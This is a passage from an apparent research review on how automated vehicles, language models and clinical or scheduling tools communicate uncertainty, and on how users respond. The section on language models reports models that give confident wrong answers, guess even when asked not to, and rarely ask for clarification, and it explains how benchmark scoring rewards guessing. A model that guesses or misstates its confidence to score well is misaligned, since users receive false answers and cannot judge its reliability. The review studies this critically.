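The colours in the simulation also carried little information. The software had access to every vehicle's future path, so its predictions were always right. Each predicted path was blue near the vehicle and red at its far end, and its length depended only on the vehicle's speed. The path of a car that might turn at the next junction had the same colours as the path of one that could only go straight on. Participants could learn from the colours that the distant future is less certain than the near future, but they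 probably knew that already.

The second study used real traffic and a real prediction program. For each vehicle, the program computed six possible paths over the next three seconds, each with a probability. From this full list, the researchers showed passengers only the best guess, the most likely path, because six paths for each of ten vehicles would have covered the road with 60 lines. Colour showed how uncertain the prediction was along that path.

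A line like this can show that the prediction is doubtful but not what else might happen. Suppose the program gives a car at a junction a 40% chance of going straight on, a 35% chance of turning left across the passenger's path and a 25% chance of turning right. The display draws a line straight ahead. Even if the whole line is red, the passenger can't tell that the most likely alternative is the dangerous left turn. This matters little to a passenger with no controls, but a driver who might have to brake would need to know about it.

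The best guess may also have often been wrong. On a public set of recorded traffic, the program's predicted end points were about 4.2 metres off on average, and its miss rate was 63%. The study's footage came from a calm town and included parked cars, so the program probably did better there. Colley and colleagues did not report how many of the lines participants saw were correct.

### What passengers concluded from the lines

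In this second study, 238 people watched almost seven minutes of footage. One group saw the predicted paths of other vehicles, one saw their own car's planned path, one saw both and one saw neither. People who saw their own car's path trusted the car more, averaging 3.71 out of 5 compared with 3.41 for those who did not. This difference was significant in an analysis that separated the effects of the two kinds of path, but a simpler test across all four groups found no significant difference in trust.

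The abstract also says that showing other vehicles' paths improved perceived safety, but neither of the paper's tests of perceived safety found a significant difference, and the result closest to significance concerned the car's own path. The displays also had no significant effect on mental workload or on people's overall ratings of their situation awareness.

The displayed paths did change people's opinion of the driving. Participants who saw no paths rated the car's steering at 5.14 out of 7 and its braking and acceleration at 4.88, while those who saw only the other vehicles' paths rated them at 6.03 and 5.62. The driving was the same in every video, so the higher ratings did not reflect better automated driving. In fact, the researchers had driven the test vehicle by hand to save processing power, and computed the predictions and the car's planned path afterwards.

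This shows the risk of judging a display by how capable it makes a system look. The lines may have given people good reasons to respect the prediction software, but they could not improve the steering. Colley and colleagues acknowledge that a real test of trust calibration would have to compare cars of different ability to see whether people's ratings differed accordingly.

We also can't tell what the uncertainty colours contributed, because every line in the second study had them. A plain blue line for the car's own path might have raised trust as much or more. One participant wrote that the colours on this path made them doubt whether the car could do the job. The researchers expect that some users may become nervous, and consider this desirable if those users expected too much of the car. Making people nervous is easier to defend when they are deciding whether to use such a car than when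 they are passengers already on the motorway.

### Repeated rides

Passengers' first reactions may not last, so two later studies followed people for three days. In the first, Jansen and colleagues asked 50 people to watch videos of real commutes every morning and evening. The software coloured vehicles blue, pedestrians and cyclists red, and traffic signs yellow, and placed symbols above pedestrians to show whether it predicted that they would cross. Viewers could see its uncertainty mostly through its mistakes, such as an outline that did not fit the person it surrounded or a cyclist in the wrong colour.

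Trust and perceived safety rose over the three days, and both were higher in the evenings. Getting used to the ride could explain the rise, although the researchers cite an earlier simulator study in which trust stayed stable over five days without an uncertainty display. The evening result is hard to interpret because the morning and evening videos showed different commutes, and participants had more practice by each evening session. Participants reacted less favourably when the detection and prediction of pedestrians were inconsistent. They also wanted to see the car's intended path and have some way to intervene.

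An outline that keeps slipping off a pedestrian is real evidence about the software, but passengers can easily misread it. The car may have located the pedestrian well enough to brake even though the outline looks poor, so a passenger who judges the car by its outlines could trust it too little. The car may also draw a perfect outline and still mispredict whether the person will cross, in which case the same passenger could trust it too much.

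In the second study, *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (Colley, Jansen and colleagues, 2026), 74 people rated simulated rides over three days. For many of them, an algorithm chose which of the car's detections, predictions and plans to display, and how large and transparent to make them. After each short ride, it used the person's ratings to generate a new design meant to increase trust, perceived safety and visual appeal, and reduce mental effort. After the first day, the researchers froze the design for some people and let the algorithm keep adapting it for others.

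People whose display kept adapting gave better ratings on every main measure. Their average mental workload fell from 7.3 to 4.4 on a 20-point scale, mostly between the first and second days. Usefulness ratings fell among people with a frozen design. The evidence that adaptation increased trust is weaker. Trust was significantly higher overall in the group whose display kept adapting, but the difference between the groups did not change significantly over the three days, so some of it may have existed on day one, before the researchers treated the groups differently.

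The study also did not isolate the effect of showing uncertainty, and using its method to do so would be risky, because an algorithm that maximises trust will tend to remove anything that makes people doubt the car, even when the doubt is justified. Such an algorithm might have hidden the seven bars in the display for Helldin's snowy road. The researchers note that they did not measure actual safety, situation awareness or takeovers, and that the adapted designs could affect how people monitor the car. Comfort may be a reasonable goal for passengers who never take over, but the same algorithm should not design a driver's display without some measure of how the driver behaves.

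### A pedestrian reading a percentage

A pedestrian can respond to a car's uncertainty by waiting to cross, but can't see the car's instruments. In *Uncertainty on Display*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied how a car could show pedestrians its level of uncertainty. The 26 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and walked across an indoor space as wide as the virtual street. In the simulation, it was night, the street had no marked crossing, and a driverless car approached at about the speed of city traffic.

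In every trial, the car stopped and projected a green zebra crossing onto the road. In two of the four versions, it braked steadily while a screen on its front showed the words "Pedestrian Detected" and either 90% or 20%. In the other two, it had no such screen and signalled uncertainty by slowing down, speeding up again and then stopping. The version signalling more uncertainty slowed to 2 metres per second and then sped up sharply to 7, while the one signalling less slowed to 4 and sped up gently to 6.

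People rated the percentages as clearer than the hesitant movement, and with the percentages they felt safer, trusted the car more and had a better overall experience. High confidence led to better ratings than low confidence on most of these measures. Seven people correctly interpreted the uneven braking as hesitation, but others thought the car had an error, was confused or was changing its mind. The movement was especially hard to interpret when it was meant to show low confidence.

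However, these results don't show that people feel safer when a car tells them how sure it is. The cars with percentages also braked smoothly, while the others lurched towards a pedestrian in the dark, so people may have been comparing good braking with bad. On average, they even thought the smoothly braking car seemed more confident at 20% than the lurching car did in its confident version. Luo and colleagues suggest that the steady braking was one reason. A smoothly braking car with no percentage would have separated the two effects, but the four versions didn't include one.

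The number was less clear than the ratings suggest. Nobody had explained it beforehand, and four people thought it showed the car's battery level. In interviews, 12 of the 26 said that learning about the car's uncertainty made them feel safer, and 10 said it made them feel less safe. One person would cross at 90% and wait at 20%, while another would not feel secure even at 95%.

The more cautious pedestrian has the better argument if the number is the chance that the car will stop. If being hit is only a thousand times as bad as waiting a few seconds, crossing in front of the moving car is worthwhile only when the chance of its stopping is above 1,000 ÷ 1,001, or about 99.9%. Both 90% and 20% are far too low, so a pedestrian should wait in either case until the car has stopped, even though the percentage can change how people feel about the car.

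The number was the car's confidence that the pedestrian meant to cross. The car handled doubt safely by stopping, even when its confidence was only 20%. A pedestrian who read 20% as the chance of being allowed to cross would have misjudged a cautious car. A coarse report such as the green crossing is more useful here, provided that the car projects it only after stopping and then stays still. One participant said that all they needed to know was whether they could cross.

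How much people care about such signals may depend on the stakes. Luo and colleagues contrast their results with a 2025 study of delivery robots by Cumbal and colleagues, in which displaying confidence made the robots seem more predictable but had no significant effect on most other measures. A delivery robot that misjudges someone's path will usually cause a delay or a bump, whereas a car could seriously injure or kill them. That danger is also a reason to study when people step off the kerb, which the researchers could have measured in the virtual crossing.

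## Hedged answers and questions from language models

MIRIAM, the chat interface for underwater vehicles, fills in fixed templates, so its designers chose every phrase about confidence in advance. A language model instead generates its wording from patterns in its training text, and a guess can read as smoothly as a well-supported answer. To report uncertainty, such a system needs an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, and wording that conveys that estimate accurately to the reader.

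Many language models now also work as agents, which carry out instructions using tools such as a web browser or a vehicle's controls. Suppose the underwater vehicle's operator types "bring it up" to such an agent. The operator might want the vehicle at the surface or only at a safe depth. The agent could act on the more likely reading, with or without a hedge such as "I think you mean the surface", list both readings, ask which is right, or decline to act. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that poor calibration is particularly evident in agents, because they repeatedly have to decide whether to act, gather evidence, check results or seek help.

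### Estimating a language model's confidence

Researchers commonly estimate a language model's confidence in one of three ways. They can read the probabilities the model gave to the words it produced, ask the model how sure it is, or have it answer several times and see how often the answers agree in meaning. Word probabilities take little computation to obtain, but they reflect uncertainty about phrasing as well as facts. A model might divide its probability between "ascending" and "rising" even if the vehicle is certainly going up.

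The first two methods gave very different results in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, where a person and a model solved a puzzle together. The person could see the target pattern but not the 24 pieces, and the model could see the pieces but not the pattern. The person described a piece, and the model had to find and place it. In 554 turns, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose the right piece 53% of the time, but the probability it gave to the chosen piece's number averaged 97%. When the researchers asked it separately how likely each piece was to be right, its confidence in the piece it had placed averaged 55%.

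An average confidence close to the true success rate still doesn't show which placements are wrong. Researchers measure this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. GPT-4.1's stated confidence scored 0.65. For factual questions, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports typical scores of 0.70 to 0.85 across many methods and models.

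With scores in this range, a system that states only what it is certain of would withhold many correct answers. The same paper gives the example of a model that is wrong 25% of the time. To reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, it would have to discard more than half of its correct ones. Out of 100 questions, it would answer fewer than 40, although it could have answered 75 correctly.

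Some kinds of ambiguity cause many more errors but barely change a model's stated uncertainty. When the puzzle researchers made the instructions vaguer, errors rose from 0% to 77%, and the models' stated uncertainty rose too. When they added pieces that looked like the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but stated uncertainty hardly changed. The models often moved their confidence to one of the look-alikes instead of dividing it among them. An agent that hedges only when its confidence is low would have given many of these wrong answers without hedging.

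### What readers infer from the wording

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well readers can tell how confident a model is. The researchers showed 301 people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old. Participants could not see the models' internal confidence, which the researchers had calculated from word probabilities.

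When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. The researchers then had the models begin their explanations with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people estimated its accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

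The size of the overestimate is hard to generalise, because the researchers chose questions from across the range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone who knew roughly how often the models were right on ordinary questions might still have overestimated their accuracy on this set. The choice of questions would not explain why longer answers seemed more reliable.

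Small changes in wording can greatly affect how far people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of those that began "I'm pretty confident it's". Few writers would expect such a large gap between the last two. A model that varies its phrasing for style could therefore change how far people rely on it even when its confidence has not changed.

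The effect of a hedge also depends on whose uncertainty it describes. In a 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, 404 people answered eight yes/no medical questions, and most of these people had help from an AI system that was right half the time. Some participants saw many answers that began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but", while others saw an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but".

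When the system used first-person hedges, people agreed with it 75% of the time, compared with 81% when it never hedged, and their accuracy rose from 64% to 73%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not significant. The first-person hedges did improve accuracy, although *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites this experiment as showing that hedges reduce acceptance without improving accuracy. However, people who answered without the system were right 74% of the time, so the hedges did little more than restore the accuracy people lost by consulting an unreliable system.

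### Hedging the right answers

The puzzle researchers tested whether hedges make people warier of wrong answers in particular. They had 210 people read recorded conversations from the instruction-giver's point of view. For each placement, participants estimated how likely it was to be right and chose to accept it, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction.

The study had five conditions. One group read the model's original messages, and another read the same messages with a precise description of the piece the model had placed. Two more groups read these descriptions with hedges added to some. In one, the researchers used the correct answers to hedge about half of the wrong placements and none of the right ones. In the other, a hedge appeared whenever the model's stated uncertainty was high. The last group read the original messages but could see the board.

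| What participants saw | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| Message and description | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong placements | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
| Original message and the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

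Hedges helped people tell right placements from wrong ones when the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to hedge. People accepted almost as many right placements as they did with the description alone, and far fewer wrong ones, though the drop in wrong ones was only just statistically significant. They did about as well as people who could see the board. But no real system could hedge this way, because it would have to know which of its answers were wrong.

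Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty generally lowered ratings. People accepted fewer wrong placements than with the description alone, but acceptance of right placements fell more. Neither change was significant, so the safest conclusion is that these hedges did not help. When a right placement had a hedge, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. When a wrong placement had no hedge, acceptance rose slightly, from 56% to 62%. People may have taken the missing hedge as reassurance, much as they do when an alarm stays silent.

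This was a hard test of the idea because the model's uncertainty contained almost no information about which placements in the study were wrong (its AUROC was 0.5, which is chance level). Of the 42 hedged placements, 69% were wrong, compared with about 64% of all placements, so hedging at random would have given nearly the same result. Hedging might still help users of a system whose confidence better separates right from wrong. Participants judged recordings, so we don't know how well they would have corrected the model in a live task.

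The descriptions may be more useful in practice because they require no estimate of confidence. They reduced acceptance of wrong placements by 21 points and left acceptance of right ones unchanged, since people could compare the piece with the one they had asked for. The vehicle's agent could do the same by replying "moving up to safe depth, 20 metres below the surface". An operator who wanted the vehicle at the surface would see the mistake, even if the agent's confidence in its interpretation was high.

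### Marking the whole answer or its parts

A long answer often contains several claims, and the model may be more certain of some than of others. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether it helps to show users which parts of an answer are uncertain. They gave 192 people eight medical questions, similar to those in Kim and colleagues' experiment, along with a language model's answers, four of which were correct. Participants could open the links in each answer or search the web before deciding.

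A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty information. Another quarter saw a bar with one score for the whole answer. The third group saw a diagram of the model's main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The last group saw red shading on individual words that the model had given a low probability.

| Where the display marked uncertainty | Agreed with the model | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Accuracy |
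|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Individual words | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

Word-level shading significantly increased agreement with the model, whether or not the model was right. Scores for the whole answer or for each step instead made people less confident in their own answers. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy.

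The step-by-step diagram also reduced checking. People who saw it opened a link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% without uncertainty information, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a substitute for outside evidence. The diagram shows how the model's arguments fit together, but its scores come from the same model, so it can't reveal a mistake that the model scores as certain.

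Less checking did not make people less accurate here, perhaps because the questions were too hard for checking to help much. One participant reported searching the web carefully and being highly confident but got only half the answers right. The same drop in checking could do more harm where a quick search would reveal the error.

The experiment also can't show that the level of detail caused these differences. The displays used different graphics and different methods of estimating uncertainty, and only one contained arguments for and against the answer. Villavicencio and colleagues chose common methods and did not select answers for the quality of their uncertainty scores, which may have been overconfident. Better-calibrated scores might have produced different behaviour. Some people found the red words useful for finding what to check, while others called them visual noise.

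### Why guessing pays

A language model may give a specific answer even when its user has asked it not to guess. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked one model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Some errors like this begin in the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues predict that if 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the resulting model will get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

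Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first abstains on the other 30 and scores 70. The second guesses, gets three more right and 27 wrong, and ranks higher with a score of 73, although its users would have received 27 false answers.

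Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state a confidence threshold t in their instructions and take away t ÷ (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

This is greater than zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. The model that guesses would score 73 − 81 = −8, while the one that abstains would still score 70. This scoring rule is the same as the earlier rule for deciding whether to report a hypothesis, with a benefit of 1 for a true report and a harm of t ÷ (1 − t) for a false one.

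Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave at most partial credit. The tests included SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix faults in software. This kind of grading also gives no credit for asking for clarification, which is a particular problem for agents. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that developers often train models on human ratings, which also discourages hedging because raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

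The mathematical argument about grading shows which behaviour earns the best score, but not how much of the guessing in real models comes from such tests. Changing the scoring would also not enable models to recognise their own errors. The first model in the example above skips exactly the right 30 questions. A model with an AUROC of 0.75 would skip many questions it could have answered correctly, so a developer who wanted fewer false answers would still have to accept fewer true ones.

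Developers also write down how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, the headings of an earlier version included "Express uncertainty" and "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". These headings don't specify how doubtful an answer must be before the model hedges or asks. A model that has learned to guess because its tests reward guessing may hedge or ask too rarely.

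### When people list everything and when they ask

If a vehicle's software is unsure why the vehicle ascended, asking the operator won't help, because the operator doesn't know either. But if the software is unsure what the operator meant by "bring it up", it can find out with one question. Some robots ask which plan to follow in this way, and people ask such questions constantly.

In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) studied when people choose to ask a clarifying question. In their first experiment, 125 people read short scenes, such as one in which a customer asks a bartender what drinks there are. The bar had either four or eight drinks, half of them alcoholic. The scene made clear either that customers almost always preferred one kind or that they were equally likely to want each. Participants could list everything, list only one kind, or ask what the customer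 was in the mood for.

An unclear preference led people to ask questions more often when there were many drinks, but not when there were few. With few drinks, it led them to list all the drinks more often. They seemed to ask mainly when a complete answer would have taken some effort.

The researchers explain this with expected regret, which is how much worse the best available answer is, on average, than the answer someone would give if they knew the customer's goal. In their model, the ideal short answer is worth 1, a short answer about the wrong kind of drink is worth 0, and a full list is worth 1 minus a penalty for its length. They estimated this penalty from participants' choices as 0.11 for four drinks and 0.32 for eight. They also estimated that people thought they had a 17% chance of being wrong about the customer when the preference was clear, and a 49% chance when it was not.

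| Drinks | Customer's preference | Best answer without asking | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | Clear or unclear | List everything | 0.11 |
| Eight | Clear | List the likely kind | 0.17 |
| Eight | Unclear | List everything | 0.32 |

The probability of asking rises with expected regret. With the estimated values, the model predicts that people will ask about 62% of the time when there are eight drinks and the preference is unclear, and about 44% when there are four drinks. The model closely matched how often people asked questions, but it did not reproduce all of their other choices. For example, people tended to favour whichever kind of drink the scene had mentioned last.

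A second experiment, with 120 people, used instructions instead of questions. Participants rated how likely they would be to act or ask when a friend told them, for example, to get a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. They were much more likely to ask when there were two possibilities than when there was one, but a third possibility made no further difference. They were also more likely to ask if a mistake would have serious consequences, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, but that effect was small, about 4 points on a 100-point scale.

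Tsvilodub and colleagues tested only people, and did not measure whether asking led to better results. Still, their model suggests an addition to the earlier rule that a robot should ask when the expected harm of a wrong action outweighs the trouble of asking. If an instruction has two readings and both fit in a short sentence, the agent can list them instead of asking. Asking is worthwhile only if the user knows the answer and the agent would act differently depending on that answer.

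The models in the puzzle study asked for clarification much less often than this rule would recommend. When they worked from images of the pieces, GPT-4.1 asked in 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 in 6.2% and GPT-5 in 16.7%, although they often chose the wrong piece when they didn't ask. GPT-5's questions were fairly well placed, though. It asked for clarification on 22% of the instructions that the model in the original recordings had got wrong, and on 11% of those that model had got right. With written descriptions instead of images, this difference was no longer significant.

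### What a question does to the person who answers it

Asking can also affect how carefully people read the answer that follows. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday tasks, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip, each with three strict requirements. An assistant asked half the participants two questions about their preferences and then followed their answers. It gave the others a recommendation immediately. In both groups, one of the three recommendations met every requirement, and the other two each broke one.

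| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the recommendation | 81 s | 55 s |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

The questions made people more likely to accept both correct and faulty recommendations, by similar amounts. A badly placed hedge has the opposite effect, making people warier of right and wrong answers alike. Part of the increase was reasonable, because the recommendations now matched people's preferences and gave them less reason to ask for changes. But matching their preferences did not make a recommendation more likely to meet the strict requirements.

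People were more likely to miss mistakes in the parts of the task that the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of recommendations with a mistake in one of those parts, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. In the smart lock task, the assistant might ask whether the participant wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommend a self-install lock that took two weeks to arrive when the participant needed it within one. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering the question made that part of the task feel settled. People may also have read a paragraph less critically because it followed their own choice. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

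The groups behaved differently, but their trust ratings did not differ significantly. The researchers fixed the number of mistakes in advance, but in real use an assistant that asks good questions may make fewer, which could outweigh the effect of users checking less carefully. Zheng and colleagues recommend that assistants show which requirements they have checked and which parts of the answer still rest on assumptions. They also suggest that an assistant could check its work more thoroughly in the parts it has asked about, where its user is least likely to find a mistake. They have not yet tested either idea.

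## What users say they want, and how they differ

Advisers often assume that people don't want to hear about uncertainty. An article in the business school INSEAD's publication, INSEAD Knowledge, describes MBA students who ask their professors to avoid probabilities and prefer a single answer. Kale, Kay and Hullman (2019), in *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty in Research Synthesis*, interviewed 11 researchers who review evidence for the US Navy and two medical centres. They concluded that such researchers need ways to communicate uncertainty that allow for decision-makers' aversion to it. However, the interviews were with people who give advice, and the article's only evidence about people who receive it is an anecdote.

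When researchers have asked people directly, the answers have mostly contradicted the assumption that users want to see only a system's best guess. If that assumption were right, a system that showed only its best guess would please its users even when it served them badly. What people want seems to depend on why the system is unsure and whether they can do anything about it.

### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

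Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, ran 11 studies with 4,806 people. Participants received advice about an uncertain event, made a forecast, and then either rated the advice or chose between two advisers. They rated confident advisers more highly than advisers who said they were "not sure". But they did not rate advisers lower for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or for saying that one event was more likely than another. Participants who chose between advisers were more likely to pick one who gave uncertain advice than one who gave certain advice.

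People seem to object more when advisers doubt their own knowledge than when they say the event itself is uncertain. Someone who says "the home team has a 70% chance of winning" sounds as though they know the odds, while someone who says "I'm not sure, but I think the home team will win" may not. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* mentions one exception, where participants disliked it when confident-seeming advisers added "probably". MIRIAM's users had raised a similar worry about hedges. A label such as "medium confidence" may avoid the problem, although these studies did not test one.

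In later work, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) studied whether people followed uncertain advice. Participants could use an adviser's forecast or their own, and some of the adviser's forecasts came with a confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability. In all but one of the studies they describe, people chose the adviser's forecast more often when it had an interval, though not every difference was significant. Intervals may therefore make advice more persuasive, which helps people only if the adviser's forecast is better than their own.

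Weather forecasts are a familiar example of uncertain advice from a technical system. *Communicating uncertainty in weather forecasts* (2008) reported a survey of the US public in which many respondents preferred forecasts that expressed uncertainty to forecasts of a single value. But the same team, Morss, Lazo and Demuth, wrote in *Understanding the Use of Forecast Uncertainty Information in Decision Making* that in many situations it is unclear whether communicating uncertainty is desirable.

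The wider evidence on credibility is mixed. In a talk, Rude (2023) listed three earlier papers suggesting that overly precise predictions make experts more credible, and eight suggesting that experts who give ranges lose no credibility, or even gain some in certain contexts.

These studies all concern how to express a single prediction. In this report's terms, a range is a coarse report, and a percentage is a best guess with a stated confidence. No participant had to choose between a list of rival answers and no answer.

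### What prescribers want on the screen

The clinicians surveyed by LaRocco and colleagues did face that choice. They read about an AI agent that prescribes new drugs by itself when its confidence is high enough and otherwise passes the case to a clinician. They then chose what the screen should show in each of the two scenarios described earlier, one where several drugs were defensible and one where the training data included few similar patients.

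| What the screen would show | Policy | Several drugs are defensible | Few similar patients in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing drugs with their relative confidence | Full list | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| The patient's clinical data only | Abstention | 15.3% | 46.9% |
| All other answers, including a single decision with or without a low-confidence label | Best guess, or no clear choice | 13.7% | 16.2% |

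Few clinicians wanted a best guess. Even if everyone in the last row had chosen one, they would make up about one in seven clinicians in the ambiguous case and one in six when the agent lacked relevant data. The share who preferred the list was 34 percentage points lower when the agent lacked relevant data than in the ambiguous case, and the share who preferred abstention was almost 32 points higher. Both differences were statistically significant.

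When a system lacks knowledge, no option had majority support among the 130 clinicians surveyed. The percentages correspond to about 61 people for abstention and 48 for the list, a gap that chance could easily produce. Some respondents wrote that they wanted both. The survey therefore does not show that clinicians in general prefer abstention in this scenario.

LaRocco and colleagues argue that the agent should abstain because nobody has validated it on such patients, and because clinicians tend to defer to a recommendation even when it is wrong. But a list of drugs might remind a clinician of one they had overlooked, even if the percentages meant little. A screen could therefore name the drugs without confidence values, but the survey did not include that option.

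The wording and order of the questions may have increased the difference between the scenarios. The clinicians read that several drugs were defensible in the ambiguous case, which strongly hints that the list is the answer. They also had to say, before choosing a display, whether the two scenarios differed enough to change how they would review the case. About 60% said the scenarios called for fundamentally different approaches, 10% saw minor differences and 23% would have treated them alike. Someone who has just said that two cases are different may feel obliged to pick different displays for them.

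Most respondents came from one university-associated hospital system, and LaRocco and colleagues expect that the polarising subject made the answers somewhat more negative than clinicians' views in general. The clinicians also answered questions about imagined cases. The survey measured what they would like to see, not whether they would prescribe better with it.

The same caution applies to the survey's strongest result. When asked how much a calibrated escalation mechanism mattered, 67.4% of the clinicians chose the answer that they would not permit AI agents to prescribe without one. Clinicians who reject AI prescribing altogether could give the same answer, so the result does not show that two thirds would permit it with such a mechanism. At most 5% supported letting AI agents issue new prescriptions without a clinician's approval, even for low-risk drugs. Support was highest, at 23.5%,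 for refills of low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions.

Clinicians also compared two agents that escalate doubtful cases with one that never escalates. On a scale where 3 meant equally safe, they gave an average of 3.71 to the agent with calibrated confidence and 2.06 to the agent without it. They apparently thought that unreliable escalation was less safe than none. That is reasonable if clinicians relax about the cases the agent does not escalate, as people do when an alarm is silent. But the label "uncalibrated" may itself have lowered the rating, because it sounds like a defect.

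### Planners who disliked the uncertainty band

Hospital staff who plan nurses' shifts were much less receptive to a display of uncertainty when they used one. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a program with 16 people at one hospital, 12 of them ward managers or their assistants and four registered nurses. The program forecast demand for care and the number of unplanned absences over the next 30 days.

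Everyone used three versions of the forecast. One showed a single line, and another added a shaded band around it, which was wider on days when the forecast was less certain. A third had the band and a comparison of last month's forecasts with what had happened. A note on the screen explained how to read the band.

Participants named the days when the staffing plan needed to change. The researchers scored their answers with the F1 measure, which equals 1 for a fully correct answer and falls when people miss a correct day or add a wrong one.

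| Forecast | Finding days that needed action (F1) | Confidence in own decisions (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Line only | 0.96 | 5.00 |
| Line and band | 0.94 | 3.94 |
| Line, band and past performance | 0.94 | 4.44 |

The uncertainty band significantly reduced people's confidence compared with the line alone, but their accuracy barely changed. Of 44 remarks about the band or its explanation, 23 were negative and five were positive. Many participants also misread the band. When asked which days were most or least certain, people often chose the days when the band was highest or lowest, although only its width showed the uncertainty. Their F1 scores on these questions were between 0.28 and 0.50.

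These results are weaker evidence against showing uncertainty than they look. Every version highlighted the days that needed action, so participants could identify those days without using the band. The experiment had no task in which knowing the uncertainty would have improved the plan, such as deciding how many nurses to keep in reserve. We also can't say whether the fall in confidence was bad. The researchers had drawn the bands by hand to suit the tasks, and participants' confidence was not significantly related to how well they did. They may have been overconfident when they saw a single line. The slight recovery with the third version could be due to practice, because everyone used that version last.

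Still, a list of competing drugs gives a clinician options to prescribe, whereas a wide band does not tell a planner what to do, and one participant asked just that. Another thought the information was of little use to an experienced planner, but said that high uncertainty about absences would be a reason to schedule spare staff. We expect this pattern from the rule for reporting thresholds, because a true report does little good if it does not affect what the user does. Similarly, the drivers with the vibrating belt were neutral about its uncertain signal when they could see the other cars for themselves.

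The planners may also have objected more to the band than to the information it showed. Rollwagen and colleagues propose replacing the band with a coloured risk category, a written warning on very uncertain days or a direct suggestion to plan for extra staff. They have not yet tested these alternatives, so we don't know whether planners would like them better.

### What divides users

LaRocco and colleagues found no meaningful differences in their main results by clinicians' years of experience, specialty or familiarity with AI, although designers often expect experts and beginners to want different things. However, only 41 respondents had prescribed for five years or less and only 35 for more than twenty. With groups that small, a difference of 20 percentage points could easily arise by chance, so a real difference of that size could have gone unnoticed.

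The other evidence on expertise is thinner. In the nurse-scheduling study, one participant thought that new planners would often use the forecast view, but this was an opinion about other people, and the researchers did not compare beginners' results with those of experienced planners. In the underwater-vehicle experiment, specialists gave their highest ratings to several brief reasons, but the experiment included no beginners, so it can't show whether their preferences differ.

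Numeracy, or skill with numbers, is a more obvious possible reason for users to differ. In *Communicating Uncertainty in Explanations of the Outcomes of Machine Learning Models*, Zukerman and Maruf (2024) asked 86 people to imagine living in a retirement village that uses AI to predict who is at risk of heart disease. Participants read a prediction and the reasons for it, and said how likely they were to accept it. They then learned how confident the program was and answered again. Some saw only a percentage, some also saw how many similar residents the program had judged correctly, and some saw both formats in turn.

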